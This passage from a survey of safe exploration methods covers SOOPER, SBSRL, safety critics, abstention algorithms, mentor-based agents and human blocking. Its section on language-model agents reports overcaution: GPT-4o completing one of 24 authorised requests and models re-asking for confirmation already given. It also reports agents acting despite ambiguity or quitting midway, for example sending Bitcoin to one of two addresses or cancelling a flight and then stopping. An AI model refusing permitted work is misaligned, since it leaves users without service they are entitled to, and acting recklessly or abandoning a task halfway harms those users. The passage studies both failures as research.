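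Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that regret against the best policy that meets the limit is sublinear, so the agent cannot perform badly throughout training and do well only at the end.

SOOPER's proofs assume normally distributed noise, known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the RKHS norm, and error bands that contain the true dynamics. Users seldom know these constants, which is also Fiedler and colleagues' objection to SafeOpt. The prior policy must also be safe under every model that is plausible at the start. The practical version uses an ensemble of neural networks and measures uncertainty by the spread of their predictions.

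In simulation, the researchers trained prior policies under the wrong physics and then let the algorithms continue learning under the right physics. The first simulator for a racing car, for instance, left out the interaction between the tyres and the ground. The researchers compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also relies on a backup policy, and with two standard methods for constrained problems, CRPO and Primal-Dual. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks, and on each it did at least as well as every other method that stayed within the limit. It also remained safe when the researchers randomly disturbed its controls by up to a quarter of their maximum setting.

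Another experiment showed that the choice of fallback affects how fast the agent learns. The researchers halved the size of the goal that a simulated robot had to find. A robot that braked whenever in doubt stayed safe, but it learned more slowly than one that fell back on a policy trained for the larger goal. Braking only prevents harm, whereas the prior policy also moves the robot towards useful places. Similarly, a cleaning robot might learn more if its fallback were to photograph the puddle from several angles rather than simply stop.

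The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted for less than a crash. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward over five repetitions of the experiment, and the measured average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

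### Requiring safety in every sampled model

SOOPER covers the worst case by adding a penalty, which can make it more cautious than necessary. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead check each policy against a finite set of models, as in the example with three temperatures. Their algorithm, SBSRL, starts with a rough model, a Gaussian process describing how the truth might differ from it, and a limit on the size of that difference. It then works as follows:

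1. It draws M complete models at random from the Gaussian process. Each is one possible account of how the world works.
2. It trims each model wherever its predictions fall outside the range that the data so far allow.
3. It looks for the policy π that solves

   maximise J_r(π, μ)

   subject to J_c(π, fₘ) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model fₘ,

   and J_s(π, μ) ≥ d_σ.

Here J_r is the expected reward under the average model μ, J_c is the expected cost, Δ is a safety margin, and J_s is the total uncertainty the agent expects to meet.
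4. It runs that policy for one episode, updates the Gaussian process and returns to step 2.
5. When no policy meets all the conditions, it drops the last condition and returns the best remaining policy.

The last condition makes the agent explore. SOOPER does this by adding an exploration bonus to the reward, and designers have to choose its size carefully. SBSRL instead requires a minimum amount of uncertainty in each episode. If the policy with the highest reward is already informative enough, the condition changes nothing. Once no safe policy can reach the minimum, the agent has little left to learn safely, so it stops exploring.

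The safety proof depends on at least one sampled model being close to the truth. The agent doesn't need to know which one, because its policy has to be safe in all of them. The margin Δ covers the small difference that remains:

true cost ≤ cost in the close model + Δ ≤ (d − Δ) + Δ = d.

The number of models needed depends on how likely a random one is to be close. If the chance is 1%, the agent needs 299 models to be 95% sure that at least one is close. The chance falls steeply as the number of measurements describing the state grows. Vignola and colleagues regard the theoretical number as a conservative worst case. Their experiments with Gaussian processes used 30 models, which would give the same assurance only if each had a nearly 10% chance of being close.

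With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that SBSRL runs has an expected cost within the limit. The algorithm stops after a finite number of episodes with a policy close to the best one it could reach by gradual, safe changes. Like SafeOpt, it may miss a better option on the far side of a dangerous region. Its assumptions resemble SOOPER's and include a known bound on the RKHS norm and at least one policy that is safe, with some slack, in every model plausible at the start.

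On two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and ended with close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks, as the robot in the drop example would have if the model predicting 30 degrees had been right.

For larger problems, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks. They state that their proofs do not cover this version. They compared it with SOOPER and MBPO, a model-based method without extra caution, on five simulated tasks with 25 runs each. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and earned more reward than the safe alternatives, while MBPO broke the limit on some tasks.

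They also used the same kind of racing car as Wendl and colleagues. SBSRL first learned from 25,000 recorded steps of safe but mediocre driving, then practised for 75 episodes. The researchers repeated this three times. The limit allowed light contact with the tyres but not hard collisions. SBSRL improved on its starting policy without exceeding the limit, while a version that used only the average of its cost estimates had higher costs during training.

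These results are encouraging for machines with physics that engineers largely understand, but both algorithms limit only the expected cost and rely on resets between episodes.

### Conservative safety critics

An agent can also be pessimistic without a model of the world. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a neural network, the safety critic, to estimate the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure. The critic needs only one safety signal, which is 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise.

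The critic is trained to overestimate danger. Training fits it to the recorded failures, but also raises its estimate for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the records. An action that the policy favours but has seldom tried therefore gets a higher danger estimate than the data alone would justify.

Before each step, the policy proposes an action at random, and the agent accepts it only if the critic's estimate is at most

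ε = (1 − γ) × (χ − v),

where γ is the discount factor, χ is the permitted failure rate and v is the rate in the previous round of training. If the agent has recently failed too often, ε falls and fewer actions pass. The agent can draw up to 100 proposals. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate, even though that is above the threshold.

The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks, such as pushing a block without toppling it and making a four-legged robot walk without falling. It reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods and earned similar or higher rewards. An earlier method that used an ensemble of critics also eventually came close to zero failures, but took longer.

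Even with χ set to 0, the agent still failed quite often early in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that an agent learning from scratch must fail a few times, because the critic must be trained on failures before it can predict them. The method is therefore unsuitable where failures could cause irreparable harm, unless the first failures happen in a simulator or come from someone else's records.

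### When caution stops the learning

Requiring every model to predict that a test is safe can block harmless tests, and adding models makes this more likely. Suppose each model has an independent 2% chance of overestimating the heat from a safe test by enough to block it. The chance that at least one model does so is about 10% with five models, 45% with 30, and 87% with 100.

A false alarm does little damage if the robot can run a smaller test to correct the model. But if one model predicts that any contact will set off the puddle, the robot will reject every contact test and can never gather evidence against that model by touching the liquid. It has to find other evidence, such as a label, or keep the area cordoned off. Designers can make the robot less pessimistic, but they cannot tell from the predictions alone whether the model that predicts danger is mistaken or is the only one that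 is right.

The opposite danger is that the true outcome lies outside the range of the models' predictions. If the models predict that the liquid will heat by 5, 8 and 12 degrees and it actually heats by 60, the robot will run the test because every model predicts it is safe. SBSRL's proof rules this out by assuming a correct limit on the initial model's error and enough samples, but using five neural networks does not guarantee that their predictions will cover the true outcome.

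### Blind spots that the models share

Suppose the robot has trained three models on 10,000 puddles of water and now finds a clear puddle of concentrated sulphuric acid. A damp mop hardly changes the temperature of water, so the models might predict that mopping this puddle will warm it by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 degrees. Even the highest prediction is far below the limit, so the robot would be confident that the acid will behave like water and would mop it up, although the water in the mop could make the acid boil and spatter.

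Pessimism cannot help here because no model predicts anything bad. A hundred models trained on the same puddles would probably make much the same prediction. A safety critic would also fail, since its records contain thousands of clear puddles that the robot mopped without harm. If the acid were brown and fuming, the models might disagree enough to stop the robot, but they might not. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training data, and that models that have settled on similar solutions can all be wrong while showing little uncertainty.

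More experience with water could make this worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) shows that uncertainty about the correct model becomes less useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs as the agent sees more familiar ones. Training the networks separately may not make them different enough. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained graph neural networks made nearly the same predictions, and still agreed when changed conditions increased their errors.

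Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured a shared blind spot in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Three models predicted the next step from camera images and the pusher's position, velocity and actions. The researchers changed the physics partway through. The table compares each measure with its value in an identical run without the change. Surprise is the difference between the predicted image and the actual one, measured in the models' internal representation.

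| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times | 2.08 times | 0.77 times |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 times | 1.30 times | 1.07 times |
| Sudden shove, at the step when it happens | 11.2 times | 5.08 times | 1.00 times |

On the slippery floor, the models' errors nearly tripled while their disagreement fell by about a quarter. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction. Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to the models' learned reliance on the pusher's velocity. The models ignored how the block had responded, which is where a change in the floor would show. The researchers therefore expect that a more varied ensemble would not fix the problem. The study tested only one type of model on one task, but the robot could easily make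 the same mistake if it judged puddles by how they look and ignored how they react.

Disagreement also becomes less reliable over long plans. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied a widely used kind of model that learns from images and found that its imagined runs tend to drift back towards familiar situations. The models then agree again, even though the real situation is different, and they may predict too much reward. In a plan for ten mop strokes, the imagined acid could turn back into water after the second stroke. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a related weakness in another image-based model. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the agent acted much as it had in training. When it acted at random, the correlation was only 0.027, too close to zero to show any relationship.

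In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, surprise did respond to the changes in physics. A robot could use it to stop after the first unexpected result. This would help if the robot were testing a drop in a sealed jar, but if it were already mopping, the signal would come too late to prevent the acid from spattering.

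## Declining to act in unfamiliar situations

Since the robot's models can all be wrong together, a simpler precaution is to leave alone any puddle that differs too much from the ones it has handled before. It is hard to decide how much difference is too much. A robot that mops only tap water does little useful work and learns nothing from the puddles it leaves. *Learning When Not to Learn*, by Sarah Liaw and Benjamin Plaut, examines whether an agent can find the boundary without anyone's advice.

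The agent starts with a policy it has already learned, such as a way of mopping that works on ordinary spills. In each of T rounds it meets a new case x, described by n measurements. It can abstain, which always earns 0, or commit, which means carrying out the policy and earning r(x). This reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The agent sees it, with random noise added, only if it commits.

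The origin represents a completely familiar case, and a case's distance from it, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar the case is. For the robot, x might be a single number, the difference between a puddle's acidity and tap water's. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing at the origin earns more than 0, and that r(x) is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss can therefore grow without limit as cases become less familiar, but only gradually.

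Regret in each round is the gap between what the agent earned and the larger of 0 and r(x). The robot incurs regret if it mops acid or leaves a harmless puddle. Methods like Li and colleagues' algorithm, which mixes a safe policy with a new one, require a limit on the harm from a single step and a safe policy with some slack. Liaw and Plaut require neither of these, only a limit on how fast harm can grow.

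### Why the agent must look before its first attempt

Suppose the distance of a puddle is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds exactly 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. Suppose also that mopping earns 1 − L‖x‖. If the robot always mops the first puddle it meets, its expected regret in that round is at least

L × E‖x‖ − 1,

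where E‖x‖ is the average distance. This is infinite, and later rounds cannot repair it, because regret in a round is never negative.

The argument still matters when the harm is finite, as it is in any real accident. If L is 1 and no puddle is further away than 2²⁰ (about a million), the first attempt loses 20 points on average, though half the time it loses only 1. About four-fifths of the expected loss comes from the strangest 3% of puddles, which a robot could easily miss in a short trial.

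The same proof also applies to an agent that waits a fixed number of rounds before it commits, or commits in the first round with some fixed probability. Many standard algorithms fail in this setting because they begin by trying every option once. An agent has to check how unfamiliar a case is before it tries anything.

### Why caution can still fail

Now suppose that every puddle in a run of T rounds is at distance T from anything familiar, with T = 1,000 and L = 1. In one possible world, the policy works everywhere and mopping always earns 1. In another, mopping earns 1 − ‖x‖, which is −999 for every puddle the robot will meet.

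The robot earns 0 every day in both worlds until it mops, so its decision whether to mop at all can't depend on which world it is in. If it mops even once, it loses 999 points in the bad world. If it never mops, it misses 1,000 points in the good one. When the two worlds are equally likely, its expected regret is at least 499.5 whatever it does. This figure grows in proportion to the length of the run, T, so the regret is not sublinear. The problem is much like the choice between the two unlabelled bottles.

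This proof works only if the distance grows with the length of the run. If every puddle were at distance 50, a bad first attempt would lose only 49 points. That loss is negligible over a million rounds, so the robot could risk the attempt to learn what happens.

### The algorithm

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm lets the agent experiment on cases that are fairly familiar and never on the rest.

1. It divides the space of possible cases into equal bins of width w = T^(−1/(n+2)). It trusts every bin that touches the ball of radius ln T around the origin.
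2. If a new case falls outside the trusted bins, the agent abstains.
3. If the case falls in a trusted bin, the agent calculates μ̂ + γ(k) + L√n × w. Here μ̂ is its average reward from k earlier attempts in that bin, and γ(k) is an allowance for noise that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The last term allows for differences between cases in the same bin.
4. If the total is below 0, the agent abstains. Otherwise it commits and adds the new reward to the bin's average.

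An agent gets no new data when it abstains, so once a bin's total falls below 0, the total never changes and the agent abstains in that bin permanently.

With one measurement and 10,000 rounds, the radius is about 9.2, the bins are about 0.046 wide, and there are roughly 400 of them. If L is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, γ(k) is about 8.7/√k with the usual constant. A bin typically closes after four attempts if mopping there loses 5 points on average, and after 83 if it loses 1 point. But if the 10,000 puddles are spread evenly over the trusted bins, each bin gets only about 25, so the robot would usually keep mopping wherever its average loss is below about 1.8 points.

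Inside the trusted region, Liaw and Plaut's agent is optimistic. It adds both allowances to its estimate for every bin, and because γ(0) is infinite, it always commits the first time it meets a case in a trusted bin. All of the method's caution comes from the radius. SafeOpt, by contrast, avoids an option until it has enough evidence to certify the option as safe.

The radius depends only on the length of the run: it is 4.6 for 100 rounds, 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million. A robot that will face a million puddles would therefore mop one at distance 13 on its first day, while a robot that will face 10,000 would never mop it. SafeOpt expands its safe set after good results near the edge, but here such results don't extend the radius, and a bad result closes at most its own bin. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that this wastes information, and suggest that a later version could use one bin's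 results to judge neighbouring bins or expand the trusted region.

The radius also does not depend on L. The expected loss from one attempt in a trusted bin can be almost L × (ln T + √n × w), which in the example is about 9 points if L is 1 and about 926 if L is 100. Even 926 points become negligible as T grows, so this loss is acceptable by the standard of regret, but it is not acceptable if it means a cleaner loses an eye. To set an absolute limit of d points on the expected loss from any attempt, designers would have to keep every trusted case within a distance of d/L. If d is 10 and L is 100, that distance is 0.1, and the robot would mop almost nothing new.

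### What the guarantee is worth

The expected regret is at most proportional to

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise and P is the probability that a case lies outside the radius. The first part is the price of learning inside the trusted region, and the second is what the agent may miss by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of cases, that probability shrinks to zero as the radius grows, so the total is sublinear.

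The bound is weak for runs of realistic length. Ignoring constants, the factor T^(2/3) × (ln T)² for one measurement exceeds T until T reaches about 24 million. With ten measurements, the corresponding factor exceeds T until T reaches around 10³⁹⁰. Liaw and Plaut say their result is most meaningful with few measurements, a limit it shares with other methods that rely on a Lipschitz condition.

How much the agent gives up by abstaining depends on how often unfamiliar cases occur. Liaw and Plaut simulated two distributions of a single measurement. Under a bell curve with a variance of 5, fewer than one case in 10,000 falls more than 9.2 from the center. About 7% of cases fall that far out under a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often.

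The experiments ran for up to 500,000 rounds and compared the cautious algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and a standard algorithm that ignores unfamiliarity when exploring. Where the policy worked everywhere, the standard algorithm did well and caution had no benefit. Where the reward was 1 − |x|, the standard algorithm still did well under the bell curve, because it seldom met anything very strange. Under the Cauchy distribution it did very badly, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. So caution of this kind matters most where extreme cases are fairly common and very harmful.

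Liaw and Plaut state other limits of the proof. The agent has to know L and σ in advance, and the cases must be independent draws from one distribution, whereas a real office changes over time. The proof also assumes that rewards change gradually, but real rewards might jump. In this model, a long enough run makes up for any single loss, so they suggest studying traps as well.

In his research agenda, Plaut also assumes that the agent cannot improve its policy as it learns, and that it can measure exactly how unfamiliar each case is. The second assumption is the hardest to meet in the office. If the robot judges puddles by their appearance, no choice of radius will keep it away from an acid that looks like water.

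### Telling language models that they may quit

Language-model agents have no ready measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, so researchers have tried telling them when to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks involving simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The requests are mostly innocent but leave out something important. In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

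Each model did every task under three sets of instructions. The ordinary instructions did not mention quitting. The second set told the agent that it could stop at any time. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out harm from any of its possible actions, or if it knew too little to act safely. It was told not to quit if another action was definitely safe, or if it could safely find out more first. To avoid tailoring this wording to the test, the team got it from a researcher who did not know which benchmark they were using.

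Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The table compares the scores under the ordinary and detailed instructions.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |
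| Average of all 12 | 0.78 → 1.18 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 25% |

On average, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Merely permitting the agents to quit raised safety by 0.17. In the Bitcoin example, an agent that had only been given permission to quit noticed that there were two addresses but sent the money to the first one anyway. Bonagiri and colleagues call this a "compulsion to act".

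The effect varied widely between models. For the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. For the six open-weight models, safety rose by only about 0.15, and all but Qwen 3 8B hardly ever quit. GPT-4o became much safer but lost over a quarter of its helpfulness score. Even after the improvement, the average safety score was close to 1, the score for an agent that probably caused mild harm or possibly caused severe harm.

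The experiment cannot show that quitting caused the improvement, because the detailed instructions also told the agents to think about danger, and that alone might have made them more careful. Plaut, who supervised the work, acknowledges this limitation and plans to add a comparison in which the instructions stress safety without mentioning quitting.

Caution may have reduced helpfulness more than it appeared to. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found that ToolEmu's helpfulness score largely measured whether the agent had completed the task safely. A reckless agent therefore scored badly on helpfulness too, so quitting lowered its score little. Plaut removed the references to safety from the scoring guide and then trained four small models to be safer, more helpful or both. Across all the resulting versions, including those trained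 on both goals at once, greater safety went with lower helpfulness, and a linear fit accounted for 77% of the variation.

An agent could still do well on both safety and helpfulness. With the revised scoring, a flat refusal typically gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, while an agent that uses its tools to find out what is safe, and then does it, typically gets 3 for both. One task calls for a "larger dosage" of a diabetes drug without saying how much. Before safety training, a model guessed 1,500 mg and changed the patient's record, but after training it asked for the dose.

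### Later tests of when to stop

Tests on newer models confirm that instructions alone are unreliable. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) gave seven models 120 requests that an agent should not yet carry out because information or permission was missing, and 24 matching requests that supplied it. For example, a request to give "Sarah" a bonus is incomplete if it doesn't specify which Sarah or how much. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of premature requests that the agent held back from, and the second is the share of matching requests that it completed.

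| Model | No instruction to be cautious | Cautious instructions | Checks outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

Cautious instructions made every model safer, but GPT-4o then completed only one of 24 authorised requests. GPT-4o and the Claude models kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. GPT-5.4-mini and the Gemini models also became more useful.

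The last column shows the results when a separate program checked each action before it took effect. The program confirmed that the required details were present and that the system was in the expected state, and it used a second language model to judge whether the user had given permission. All seven models had their best safety results in this condition. But such checks can only block actions, so they cannot explain why Claude Opus 4.6 completed far more authorised requests than it did without them. The difference may come from the instructions, which also varied between the three conditions. The usefulness figures are also rough, because they are based on only 24 authorised requests.

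*AgentAbstain* tested 17 models available by May 2026 in a wider set of situations. It uses 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%.

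On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should have done but only 59% of those they should have declined. Models that could do a task were no better at recognising the version they should decline. They were also not noticeably more careful with tasks that would change something than with tasks that only asked for information. When the problem emerged partway through a task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen the evidence. In those cases, the agent needed to act on the evidence it had, and better detection of unfamiliar cases would not have taught it to do so.

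### When doing nothing causes harm

Liaw and Plaut's model gives abstaining a reward of exactly 0, so it doesn't account for harm that inaction allows. For example, a chemical puddle that a robot leaves alone may run under a door or reach another chemical. Plaut gives another example, a ToolEmu task in which a user reports a fire and asks the agent to send firefighters, where refusing could be one of the least safe responses.

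With the earlier figures for the spill, mopping at once loses 91 points on average. If the unattended liquid does 2 points of damage a minute, leaving it is better than mopping blindly only if someone deals with it within about 45 minutes. That limit rises to about eight hours if the designers count an injury as −10,000 instead of −1,000. Damage during the wait also makes a less reliable test worth running. If help is ten minutes away, leaving the spill loses 20 points, and the drop test is worthwhile with a miss rate of up to about 26%, compared with 7.5% if leaving the spill did no damage.

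These calculations assume that the robot knows how fast the damage grows. If it doesn't, and both mopping up the puddle and leaving it might do unlimited harm, the robot has no safe option, and the proofs about abstaining no longer apply. It can still cordon off the puddle and point a camera at it to see whether the liquid is spreading. Liaw and Plaut's agent never gets this kind of information by abstaining.

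Stopping halfway through a task can also do harm. In *AgentAbstain*, seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before they detected that the instructions for booking a new one contradicted each other. They then stopped, which left the traveller with no flight. They should have declined before cancelling, just as the robot should check, before it wets the puddle, whether it can finish mopping.

Whether leaving a spill counts as harming someone, or only as failing to help, depends on what the outcome is compared with. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm relative to a chosen default action, which need not be doing nothing. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) describes two cases that have the same causal structure and differ only in the default. If Batman doesn't give Robin a set of golf clubs, he hasn't harmed Robin, who had no reason to expect them. If Batman doesn't tip a waiter in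 the United States, he arguably has harmed the waiter, who depends on tips and nearly always gets one.

By that reasoning, a delivery robot that drives past a puddle may harm nobody, while a cleaning robot that does the same may harm the person who slips, because the staff rely on it to deal with spills. A designer who sets the reward for abstaining to 0 treats doing nothing as harmless in both cases. A cost signal that counts only damage the robot causes by moving has the same effect, and the robot will learn that there is no penalty for leaving a spill.

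A good fallback policy therefore has to do more than stop the robot. It might close a door to contain fumes, or lay absorbent material around the puddle without touching it. Neither suits every hazard, since the absorbent won't stop a gas and a closed door could trap someone inside. Even a well-chosen barrier only limits the harm until somebody comes to deal with the liquid.

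## Asking a person what is dangerous and what is wanted

If the caretaker who comes to deal with the spill recognises drain cleaner and leaves the mop in the cupboard, the robot learns that mopping this liquid is dangerous without anyone having to try it. Researchers call such a person a mentor or an advisor. A mentor also solves the problem of the two unlabelled bottles, where any algorithm working alone must expect to lose at least half the available reward. A robot that watches the caretaker pick up the right bottle can avoid any loss.

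An agent that can ask for help also needs a way to decide when to ask, as Plaut and colleagues point out, and this is the hard part. If a robot never asks, it has to learn by trial and error, but if it asks about every puddle, a person has to stay beside it all day. Researchers have proved guarantees for three different rules for deciding when to ask.

### Doing only what the advisor might do

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor at each step. If it delegates, the advisor's action takes effect as though the agent had chosen it, and the agent sees both the action and the result. The advisor doesn't have to be an expert, but it must be what Kosoy calls "sane", which means that it never enters a trap and that in every state it has at least a small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run.

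The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it.

1. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action cannot lead into a trap, and the agent goes ahead.
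3. Otherwise it delegates.
4. It updates the probabilities after each step and drops any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

Under one hypothesis, the acid is in the left bottle, and under the other, it is in the right. Suppose the robot picks the first hypothesis, so it wants to use the bottle on the right. Under the second hypothesis, the caretaker would never touch that bottle, so the robot delegates to the caretaker. The caretaker uses the bottle on the right, which rules out the second hypothesis, and the robot never needs to ask about the bottles again.

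Let H be the number of steps the agent effectively plans ahead. Kosoy proved that regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and the number of delegations at most in proportion to H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, the limits are 1,000 points of regret and 10 delegations when H is 10,000. Regret is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can outperform its advisor. For example, if the caretaker picks at random among five safe cleaning methods, the robot learns that all five are safe and can then work out which is best.

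The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and it requires one of the hypotheses to be true. The worst-case regret bound grows slightly faster than the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses, so ten times as many hypotheses make the bound over 30 times as large. A list of hypotheses that covered every liquid an office robot might meet would be so long that the bound would be of little use.

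### Asking when there is something to learn

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues proposed as an alternative to agents that try everything, doesn't need a finite list. It starts with beliefs about every computable environment, and with separate beliefs about how its mentor chooses actions. At each step it lets the mentor act with probability

β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, (η/m) × V),

where the sum runs over periods of m steps that start now or started recently. V is the information the agent expects to gain by letting the mentor act for the whole period, and the designer chooses η. Information gain measures how far the agent's beliefs about the environment and the mentor would shift. For the bottles, seeing the caretaker's choice settles a fifty-fifty question, which is worth one bit. After that the robot has nothing left to learn about the bottles and soon stops asking.

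Cohen and colleagues proved that Mentee's probability of deferring to its mentor goes to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The first result holds because Mentee's starting beliefs leave only a finite amount to learn. If it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would eventually gain more information than there is to learn. The second holds because Mentee eventually predicts the results of the mentor's policy correctly, and it would switch to that policy if it were clearly better than its own.

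Mentee explores safely, but Cohen and colleagues say that it has no guarantee of safety overall. When it isn't deferring, it takes the action that looks best on its current beliefs, which may be wrong. In the bottle example, with η at 0.1, the value Cohen and colleagues used in their main experiment, the robot has only about a 6% chance of deferring on the first day. Otherwise it uses one of the bottles, because an even chance of a working pump looks better than earning nothing. It therefore has about a 47% chance of destroying its pump that day. The theorem still holds when this happens because, like asymptotic optimality, it does not take past mistakes into account.

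The three asymptotically optimal agents all fell into traps in the experiment on the 10 × 10 grid. Mentee had a mentor that knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps and, over 20 simulations, earned more reward on average than the mentor or any of the three other agents. The mentor's random steps often led it away from the rewards, while Mentee could go back to them. Even an aimless mentor can be very useful, but this one knew every trap in advance, whereas a caretaker won't recognise every chemical.

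### Asking when nothing similar has come up before

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, because a real agent seldom meets exactly the same situation twice. Their agent has no prior knowledge of the environment and no resets, so it has to carry over what it learned in one state to similar states. They call the assumption that makes this possible local generalization. If the mentor's action in state s′ is used in state s instead of the mentor's action for s itself, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most

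L × ‖s − s′‖,

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states and L is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know. The agent works as follows:

1. A standard learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do in the current state.
2. The agent looks through its stored cases for the nearest one in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If the distance is greater than a threshold ε, the agent asks, copies the mentor and stores the new case.
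4. If the distance is smaller, it takes the predicted action. It still asks at random now and then, to improve its predictions.

The robot may ask about a puddle that looks ordinary, because it compares the puddle only with cases where the mentor took the same action. If the caretaker has mopped fifty similar puddles with water and the robot predicts bleach, none of those fifty cases counts.

The proof limits both the number of wrong predictions the agent acts on and the harm from each, which is at most L × ε. The threshold shrinks as the planned run gets longer, fast enough that the total extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run, compared with the mentor, goes to zero, which is a stronger guarantee than sublinear regret.

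Plaut and colleagues then prove that an agent that avoids catastrophe in this sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. They split regret into the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, and the loss from ending up in worse states than the mentor. The agent never sees rewards, so its behaviour can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The safety guarantee therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Some of these definitions count drifting away from the mentor's states as the catastrophe, so the guarantee also limits the loss from worse states.

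Regret here compares two complete runs from the same starting point, so an agent that enters Hell while its mentor enters Heaven has a regret of T − 1 after T steps. Mentee's guarantee would still hold after that mistake.

Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of measurements that describe a state. With one measurement and a million steps, and ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions. With ten measurements it is about 530,000, so the robot would ask at more than half of its steps. To bring that below 1%, it would need a run of about 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting the agent with recorded examples, so that it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

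The agent must also be able to measure distances between states exactly. Plaut and colleagues consider a spot on an X-ray whose cancer risk rises abruptly once it is wider than 3 mm. A good encoding of states would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as far apart. Without such an encoding, a robot that judges puddles by appearance might mop up a clear acid without asking.

| | Assumptions | Guarantee | Main weakness |
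|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and an advisor who never enters a trap | Sublinear regret against the best policy, with few delegations | The truth must be on the list of hypotheses |
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | A computable environment, and a mentor whose policy is among those the agent considers | Does at least as well as the mentor in the end, and asks less and less | Can destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs |
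| Plaut and colleagues | Local generalization, and exact distances between states | Sublinear regret against the mentor from the start, with sublinear questions | Needs a huge number of questions when states are complex |

### People who block dangerous actions

In an older approach, the person decides when to step in. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent learn to play three Atari games, which were slowed down to give the person time to react. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person blocked the action and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

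Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose an outcome to forbid in each game. They picked outcomes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the game.

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
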